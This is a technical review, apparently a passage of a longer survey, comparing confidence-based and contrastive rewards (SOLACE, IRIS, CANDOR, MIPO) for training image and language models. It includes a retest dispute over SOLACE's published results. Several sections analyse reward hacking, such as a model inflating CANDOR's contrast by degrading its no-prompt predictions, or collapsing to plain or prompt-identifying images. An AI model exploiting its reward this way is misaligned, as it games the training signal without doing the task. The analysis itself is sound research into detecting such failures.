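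However, SOLACE undid about two thirds of the earlier gain in PickScore. The first stage had raised the score from 22.34 to 23.50, and SOLACE lowered it to 22.73. It also undid four fifths of the gain in HPSv2.1. Kim and Cho describe the loss on the target reward as mild, which fits the GenEval and OCR cases better than the PickScore case.

SOLACE did more than return the model to its original state, since the final GenEval score was higher than both the original 0.65 and the 0.71 from SOLACE alone. But the second stage did not include the external reward, so nothing directly rewarded keeping the PickScore gains. Training on both rewards at once would better test whether denoising confidence can prevent hacking while the external reward is active.

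The KL penalty may also have contributed to the recovery. Kim and Cho describe the reference model as SD3.5-M with the adapter switched off. If the second stage continued training the same adapter, the penalty would have pulled the model back towards the original SD3.5-M, whatever the reward. A run with the KL penalty but no reward would show how much of the GenEval improvement came from that pull and how much from denoising confidence.

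## Why simple images look confident: the IRIS and CANDOR corrections

SOLACE's training settings keep the model from producing blank images, which Kim and Cho saw only when a run failed. But denoising confidence may favour plainer images in every group of rollouts, even when all the images in a group look normal. Years earlier, researchers had found a similar bias in generative models that weren't being trained on their own confidence.

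### Likelihood models and plain images

Some generative models can calculate an image's likelihood, which is the probability density they assign to it. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that these models can give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those they learned from. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper also shows that a simplified version of one model, Glow, would have this problem whatever parameter values training found. It concludes that the models seemed to capture low-level pixel statistics more than image content.

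Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the problem to how strongly an image's complexity affects its likelihood. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one of their experiments, which started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, enlarging the result to the original size each time. The simpler images could get higher likelihoods, even though none of them depicted anything.

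Serrà and colleagues corrected for this by compressing each image with an ordinary compression program and using the file size as a measure of complexity. Suppose a model needs 3.5 bits per pixel value to encode a familiar, detailed photograph and 2.0 bits for an unfamiliar, plain image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the plain image looks more familiar. If the compression program needs 5.0 bits for the photograph and 1.5 for the plain image, subtracting these from the model's numbers gives −1.5 and 0.5. The plain image now has the higher score, which correctly marks it as unfamiliar. In likelihood terms, the correction compares the trained model with a general-purpose one that also assigns high likelihood to plain images.

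A related explanation, from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), is that a model does not usually produce the images to which it assigns the highest likelihood. If an image consists of 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 1, the image with the highest density is all zeros. Its density is about $e^{500}$ times that of a typical sample, yet the model would practically never draw it. The paper's test therefore flags images with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. The test fails when unfamiliar images have ordinary likelihoods, as CIFAR images did for a Glow model trained on faces.

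These findings apply to SOLACE because a diffusion model's denoising errors, suitably weighted and summed over all noise levels, give a bound on its likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects this bound too, particularly the part from low noise levels. SOLACE's reward uses the same kind of error, so it probably has the same bias.

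### IRIS rewards uncertainty

*IRIS* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2025) found a link between confidence and plainness in Janus-Pro, a different kind of image generator. It generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, so a trainer can calculate its self-certainty directly from the next-token probabilities.

Chen and colleagues first trained two models on external rewards and tracked how self-certainty changed. It rose steadily in a Qwen language model rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. It fell in Janus-Pro-1B, which was rewarded with the average of four image scores. These scores came from HPSv2, a model of human preferences; an object detector; a model that answers questions about images; and a model that judges how well an image matches its prompt. The researchers also observed that Janus-Pro drew simple, uniform images when its self-certainty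 was high and more detailed ones when it was low.

IRIS (Intrinsic Reward Image Synthesis) therefore uses the negative of self-certainty as its only reward. Before drawing an image, Janus-Pro writes a description of the scene, and the reward covers the tokens of both the description and the image. The main runs used GRPO for 800 updates on the 553 GenEval prompts, with eight descriptions per prompt and one image per description.

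The paper's formula adds the negative self-certainty of all tokens without dividing by length. No token can contribute more than zero, so writing extra words never raises the reward. The descriptions still became more vivid and detailed during training, probably because the reward is higher for passages with many plausible continuations, and imaginative description has more of these than a plain restatement of the prompt.

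The table compares IRIS with T2I-R1, which trains Janus-Pro on the four external scores together. T2I-CompBench tests whether a model gives objects the right attributes and positions. WISE tests the model on prompts that require world knowledge, and TIIF-Bench tests how well it follows short and long instructions.

| Model | T2I-CompBench | WISE | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | 0.334 | 0.28 | 0.503 | 0.542 |
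| with T2I-R1 | 0.379 | 0.38 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| with IRIS | 0.378 | 0.37 | 0.566 | 0.568 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.385 | 0.46 | 0.620 | 0.602 |
| with T2I-R1 | 0.399 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.617 |
| with IRIS | 0.391 | 0.47 | 0.626 | 0.633 |

With the 1B model, IRIS did about as well as training on the four external scores combined. The gains were much smaller with the 7B model, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its stronger starting ability. They also trained models on one external score at a time. On WISE, IRIS beat all three of the single scores they report for the 1B model, but with the 7B model, training on the prompt-matching score did better, reaching 0.485 compared with 0.471 for IRIS.

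The main weakness of rewarding uncertainty is that it can make images more attractive but slightly less accurate. On the three measures that WISE combines, the 7B model's realism rose from 0.547 to 0.571 and its aesthetic quality from 0.553 to 0.621, but its consistency with the prompt fell from 0.434 to 0.421. In the 1B model, however, consistency rose from 0.242 to 0.318.

### The opposite risk

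A model gets the highest possible IRIS reward, zero, by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which means choosing each part of the image at random. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they maximised uncertainty directly by gradient descent instead of with GRPO. After hundreds of updates, the model produced meaningless images.

With GRPO, the images remained coherent for all 800 updates. Chen and colleagues explain that GRPO only reinforces the most uncertain images among those the model already draws, so the model stays close to sensible ones. GRPO also made Intuitor more stable than training directly on self-certainty, but it did not prevent collapse in longer runs. IRIS could also collapse in longer runs, since its reward keeps rising with uncertainty even after more detail stops being useful.

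Other tests changed the reward for the description and the image separately. Reducing certainty about the description alone had little effect. Reducing certainty about the image alone worked at first, but quality fell rapidly after about 200 updates. Quality also fell rapidly when training reduced certainty about the description and increased it for the image, which supports the claim that confident images are worse. These comparisons used the four external scorers and the same GenEval prompts as training. At least one scorer predicts human preferences and may give higher scores to richly detailed images, so the tests may overstate how much detail improves an image.

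IRIS and SOLACE reward opposite things, and both report gains. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the two rewards measure different quantities in different models. But neither reward compares the image's score with what the model would have predicted without the prompt, so both can reward a degree of complexity unrelated to the prompt.

### Testing confidence within a prompt

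GRPO needs a reward that is higher for the better images in a prompt's group. Kim and Cho's measurements did not show whether denoising confidence meets this requirement. Lee and colleagues tested this with the untrained SD3.5-M, generating 16 images for each GenEval and OCR test prompt.

They first compared confidence with complexity, measured as the logarithm of each image's PNG file size. PNG compresses images without losing information, so a flat background takes little space and fine texture takes a lot. Within a prompt's group, the correlation between confidence and complexity was −0.75 on GenEval and −0.74 on OCR. Squaring these values gives about 0.55, so a linear relationship with complexity accounts for more than half of the variation in confidence.

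Next, they used the benchmarks' own scoring programs to find pairs of images in which one was more correct than the other. The more correct image had the higher confidence in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on OCR, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Complexity was little better at predicting correctness, at 53% and 50%. So, at least for this model, rewarding detailed images would give the trainer almost no information about whether an image follows its prompt. IRIS uses a different measure on a different model, but this result suggests that reversing the preference for plain images is not enough to correct it.

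Confidence did somewhat better under SOLACE's training conditions, which use a CFG scale of 4.5 instead of 7.0. On training prompts for the two tasks, it ranked 55.0% and 52.2% of pairs correctly, although it still correlated strongly with plainness. So the reward may carry a little useful information during training, which could help explain some of the gains Kim and Cho reported.

Giving the scorer the prompt barely changed the ranking. When Lee and colleagues recalculated confidence without the prompt, the result correlated at 0.999 with the original score within each group.

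### How the contrast cancels difficulty

CANDOR (Contrastive Alignment from Null-referenced Denoising lOg-Ratio) keeps SOLACE's measurement but makes it twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The reward at each noise level is

$$D = \log \text{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \text{MSE}(c).$$

Both errors also include SOLACE's tiny constant $\delta$, which hardly matters unless an error is close to zero. $D$ is large when the prompt helps the model recover the noise. The idea is that texture makes an image harder to denoise with or without the prompt, but the prompt should help only if the image contains what the prompt describes.

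Suppose an image's complexity multiplies both errors by the same factor $h$, so that $\text{MSE}(\varnothing) = hu$ and $\text{MSE}(c) = hp$. Then

$$D = (\log h + \log u) - (\log h + \log p) = \log u - \log p,$$

and $h$ cancels. The table applies this to three invented images for one prompt, one of them wrong. The two correct images differ only in complexity, which multiplies both errors by 0.6 in the plain one.

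| | Detailed, correct | Plain, correct | Plain, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without the prompt | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Error with the prompt | 0.485 | 0.291 | 0.297 |
| Confidence, $-\log\text{MSE}(c)$ | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.21 |
| Advantage from confidence | −1.41 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Contrast, $D$ | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Advantage from the contrast | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Confidence reinforces the plain, wrong image and discourages the detailed, correct one. The contrast treats both correct images alike and discourages the wrong one. A simple difference between the errors would not treat the correct images alike, because it would be 0.015 for the detailed correct image and 0.009 for the plain correct one.

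The cancellation depends on complexity multiplying both errors. If complexity instead added 0.2 to both errors of the plain, correct image, they would become 0.500 and 0.491, and $D$ would fall from 0.030 to 0.018, so the contrast would still favour plain images. But in Lee and colleagues' measurements, $D$ correlated only weakly with complexity (0.12 on GenEval and 0.11 on OCR), so multiplication seems to be a good approximation.

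The prompt reduced the error by only about 2%. For a fixed set of the base model's images, the average log error was −0.9834 without the prompt and −1.0035 with it. Differences in image complexity can easily change the error by more than this, which explains why the prompt hardly affected SOLACE's ranking. CANDOR isolates the prompt's effect, and GRPO's normalisation then makes it large enough to train on.

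### How well the contrast ranks images

The contrast ranked 60% of pairs correctly on GenEval and 63% on OCR. Removing the remaining effect of file size did not change these results, so the improvement does not come from a preference for detail. At the training CFG scale, the contrast ranked 61.5% of pairs correctly for both kinds of prompt.

The ranking is still wrong for nearly four in ten pairs. It can be useful for training if those mistakes vary from prompt to prompt, because they then tend to cancel when an update combines many groups. Wilson and colleagues found that systematic errors in language models' majority votes did much more damage than random ones. Confidence makes systematic errors because it favours plain images for every prompt.

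Lee and colleagues tested several versions of the reward on the same images without training a model. Adding ordinary confidence to the contrast lowered its accuracy to 57% and 60%, and the combined reward again favoured plain images. Replacing the empty prompt with another prompt from the same benchmark gave 62% on GenEval and 61% on OCR, so the empty prompt is convenient but not necessary.

Scores at the lowest noise level were almost useless, ranking 52% of pairs correctly on GenEval and 51% on OCR. This fits the earlier finding that image complexity affects a diffusion model's likelihood most at low noise. Like SOLACE, CANDOR standardises the scores at each noise level, which gives the uninformative level as much influence as the others. Either leaving out the two lowest levels or removing the standardisation raised accuracy to 62% on GenEval and 65% on OCR. Lee and colleagues kept the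 two levels and the standardisation in the training runs to match SOLACE's recipe.

The contrast has an interpretation in information theory. If the errors gave exact log-likelihoods for an image $z_0$, their difference would estimate

$$\log \frac{p(z_0 \mid c)}{p(z_0)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid z_0)}{p(c)}.$$

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. For a given prompt, it is highest for the image that makes the prompt easiest to guess. But denoising errors give only bounds on the likelihoods, and the difference between two bounds may not be close to the difference between the likelihoods themselves. Lee and colleagues therefore use this equation only as motivation.

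### Training on the contrast

The main run trained SD3.5-M for 2,000 iterations with the settings reported for SOLACE, including the text-rendering prompts. Calculating the reward takes twice as much compute, because each noise probe needs one network evaluation with the prompt and another without it.

| Model | GenEval | OCR | Aesthetic | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
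| SD3.5-M | 0.687 | 0.626 | 5.38 | 22.37 | 0.283 | 0.91 |
| with SOLACE, public version | 0.692 | 0.626 | 5.35 | 22.36 | 0.276 | 0.86 |
| with CANDOR | 0.706 | 0.704 | 5.45 | 22.56 | 0.297 | 1.09 |
| SD3.5-M, best CFG scale for each score | 0.690 | 0.644 | 5.38 | 22.37 | 0.283 | 0.93 |

CANDOR raised the OCR score from 0.63 to 0.70 and the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.71. The OCR gain is more convincing, although the training prompts were of the same kind as the test prompts. Chance could account for much of the GenEval gain, because each model's score has a standard error of about 0.01 if the test's 2,212 images are treated as independent. Unlike SOLACE, CANDOR also raised all the preference scores.

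Most of the improvement had appeared by iteration 1,040, when GenEval was 0.715 and OCR 0.701. Nearly a thousand further iterations changed these scores little and did not cause a collapse. The images became somewhat more complex, with the average PNG file growing from 334 to 374 KiB on GenEval and from 377 to 418 KiB on OCR. The growth may be harmless, since text and additional objects make files larger, but it is worth watching in longer runs because the contrast correlates slightly with complexity.

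Training on the contrast might have produced the gains simply by teaching the model to imitate stronger CFG, which also uses the difference between predictions with and without the prompt. To check this, Lee and colleagues tested the untrained model at five CFG scales from 4.5 to 13. They used the test results to choose the best scale for each measure, which favours the untrained model.

Stronger guidance raised the OCR score only to 0.644 and did not match CANDOR on any preference score. On GenEval, the best guidance scale gave 0.690, which Lee and colleagues call comparable to CANDOR's 0.706. So guidance could explain much of the small improvement in composition, but not the improvement in text rendering.

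### Raising the contrast without better images

A model could also raise $D$ by getting worse at denoising without the prompt. That would raise the first term, and therefore the reward, even if the images and the predictions with the prompt stayed the same. This shortcut is possible because CANDOR calculates both errors with the current policy.

Lee and colleagues checked for this form of reward hacking by scoring the same images from the original model before and after training, with the same noise. Without the prompt, the average log error fell slightly, from −0.9834 to −0.9869, which means the prediction improved. With the prompt, the error hardly changed, going from −1.0035 to −1.0036. The average contrast on these images therefore fell from 0.0201 to 0.0167. If this reward hacking had been general, the contrast should have risen.

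The check does not cover the images that the trained model generates. A network could become worse at denoising these new images without the prompt and still denoise the old images well. Scoring the new images with both the original and trained models would test this more directly.

The contrast also leaves a different shortcut open, and the earlier Gaussian calculation for blank images shows how it could work. If the images for every prompt have a variance of 0.01 around the same blank image, an adapted scorer has an error of 0.04 at $t=0.5$, with or without the prompt. The contrast is therefore zero, and drawing the same blank image for every prompt gets no reward.

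But suppose the model learns a different picture for each prompt and draws it almost identically every time. With the prompt, the scorer can predict the picture, and its error is again 0.04. Without the prompt, it can't tell which of the pictures to predict. If the pictures vary across prompts with a variance of about 1, the error is about 2, and the contrast is log(2/0.04) = 3.9. This policy gets a high reward because its pictures identify their prompts, even if they illustrate the prompts badly and show no variety within each prompt.

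The KL penalty and GRPO's gradual updates make such an extreme result unlikely in a short run, and the CANDOR images follow their prompts. But none of the eight scores in the main comparison measures variety among images for the same prompt. *Alignment-Guided Score Matching for Text-to-Image Alignment in Diffusion Models* reports a related problem with SoftREPA, which trains on matching and mismatched text-image pairs. SoftREPA's contrastive objective can penalise the mismatched pairs too strongly, which leads to characteristic failures.

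### The conflict over SOLACE's results

Lee and colleagues also tested the models that Kim and Cho released, and got results that differ from the published ones in important ways. The table includes the three models that other researchers had trained on external rewards, before and after further training with SOLACE.

| Model | GenEval, original | GenEval, retest | OCR, original | OCR, retest | PickScore, original | PickScore, retest |
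|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 22.34 | 22.37 |
| with SOLACE | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 22.41 | 22.36 |
| Trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 22.51 | 22.53 |
| then SOLACE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 22.50 | 22.47 |
| Trained on OCR | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 22.45 |
| then SOLACE | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 22.45 | 22.38 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 23.50 | 23.47 |
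| then SOLACE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 22.73 | 22.70 |

The largest disagreement concerns the model trained on PickScore. The rise in its GenEval score after SOLACE had been the strongest evidence that SOLACE could repair damage from an external reward. In the retest, the model already scored 0.75 before SOLACE and dropped to 0.72 afterwards. By these measurements, the external reward had not harmed composition.

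The two sets of PickScores are within 0.07 of each other in every row. This suggests that both groups tested the same models, or very similar ones, and that the disagreement comes from how they generated or scored the images for GenEval and OCR.

With one small exception, the retest scores on GenEval and OCR are higher or unchanged for the starting models and lower or unchanged for the SOLACE models. A stricter or more lenient scoring program would probably have moved all the scores in the same direction. This pattern would be better explained if one of the studies evaluated the starting models differently from the SOLACE models.

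Kim and Cho took at least one GenEval score in their main comparison from an earlier paper. That score was for SD3.5-L, and their own test of the model gave a score 0.20 lower. Some starting scores for the other models may also have come from elsewhere, in which case the reported gains would mix the effect of training with the effect of a different setup. However, the SD3.5-L example suggests that their own tests would give lower scores, and they reported higher ones after SOLACE.

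The scoring rules may also differ. Kim and Cho describe a counting score with partial credit, so an image with three surfboards instead of four earns 0.75. Lee and colleagues used GenEval's official procedure and averaged the results over its tasks. Partial credit would normally raise scores, but Kim and Cho's score for the original model was the lower of the two. With this many images, chance alone can't explain a gap of 0.21.

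The retest has one clear advantage, since SD3.5-M and all the models trained from it started each image from the same noise, which removes some of the random variation between them. But Lee and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. An independent group could settle much of the dispute by running the same evaluation program on all eight models.

They also continued training the three externally trained models with CANDOR. The PickScore model improved from 23.47 to 23.55 on PickScore and from 0.73 to 0.76 on OCR, but its GenEval score fell from 0.75 to 0.74. CANDOR raised PickScore and ImageReward for all three models but lowered another preference score, UnifiedReward, for two of them.

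### Why the retrained version got worse

The public SOLACE model neither gained nor lost much in the retest, but a new run did far worse. Lee and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with their CANDOR recipe, changing only the reward, which they set to absolute confidence. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on every measure, with GenEval at 0.474 and OCR at 0.446. The average PNG file shrank by 36% on GenEval and 46% on OCR, a sign of simpler images, as the correlation between confidence and complexity would suggest.

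The same recipe worked with CANDOR's reward, so the recipe alone cannot have caused the failure. The difference from Kim and Cho's stable run is harder to explain, because the settings reported for the two methods match.

One known difference is in the noise probes. Kim and Cho add the same noise patterns to every image in a group, whereas Lee and colleagues draw new patterns for each image and reuse them only for the two errors they compare. With independent probes, an image can score higher than another because it received easier noise. This effect is probably small, since each error is averaged over eight probes and all the elements of a latent. Random differences would also make the rankings less reliable without consistently favouring plain images. Shared probes might even make the rankings favour plain images more consistently.

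Chance may have mattered more, because SOLACE's standard settings seem close to unstable ones. Kim and Cho's model collapsed when they trained on more than 60% of the denoising steps, and it got worse with 32 rollouts per prompt. A small difference in software or random numbers could therefore push one run towards plain images and leave another stable. Lee and colleagues report a single seed, 42, so their result shows the recipe can fail but not how often. Repeating the training several times with shared probes and several times with independent ones would separate these explanations.

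CANDOR's success is likewise limited to one seed and one base model in a recent preprint. Computing its two errors requires a model that can make predictions without a prompt, which most image models can do because CFG requires it. CANDOR rewards only the link between prompt and image, so training for a particular style or preference still needs another reward.

### A similar contrast for text

Language models have a version of the simplicity problem, since a stock reply can be very likely for almost any prompt. *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) addresses this with Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO). For each prompt, the model writes one response to that prompt and another to a random, unrelated prompt. MIPO then trains the model to favour the first response over the second as an answer to the original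 prompt, using Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training on pairs of responses.

Nam and colleagues show that with ideal sampling this amounts to maximising the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the average probability of the response over all prompts. With the KL weight of 1 in their objective, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^2 / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$.

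Suppose a stock reply has a probability of 0.6 for this prompt and an average of 0.5 over all prompts, while a specific reply has a probability of 0.4 for this prompt and an average of 0.1. A likelihood reward with the same KL weight would square the probabilities for this prompt and renormalize them, raising the stock reply to 0.69 and lowering the specific one to 0.31. MIPO's reward also divides by the averages, which lowers the stock reply to 0.31 and raises the specific one to 0.69.

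MIPO's contrast would remove the incentive to give the constant answer that Shafayat and colleagues observed, because a response that is equally likely for every prompt has a ratio of 1 and a reward of zero. But the contrast does not measure correctness. If a trick question reliably leads the model to the same wrong answer, that answer is much more likely with the question than without it, and MIPO rewards it.

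The method is therefore best suited to tasks where the response should depend on details in the prompt, such as explaining random variables differently to a mathematics PhD and a seventh grader. In personalisation tests on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, MIPO mostly did 3% to 16% better than prompting the models with the same personal details. It also improved mathematics and multiple-choice results by 1% to 4% on average, and by up to 20% for the smallest Llama models.

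MIPO calculates its reward with the frozen starting model. Nam and colleagues argue that a reward based on the current policy could lead to hacking, because the policy might raise it by manipulating its own probabilities without giving better responses. CANDOR is exposed to this risk because it scores with the current model during training. A frozen scorer would stop the image model from raising its reward by worsening its no-prompt predictions, though the model could still learn to produce images on which the frozen contrast is wrong.
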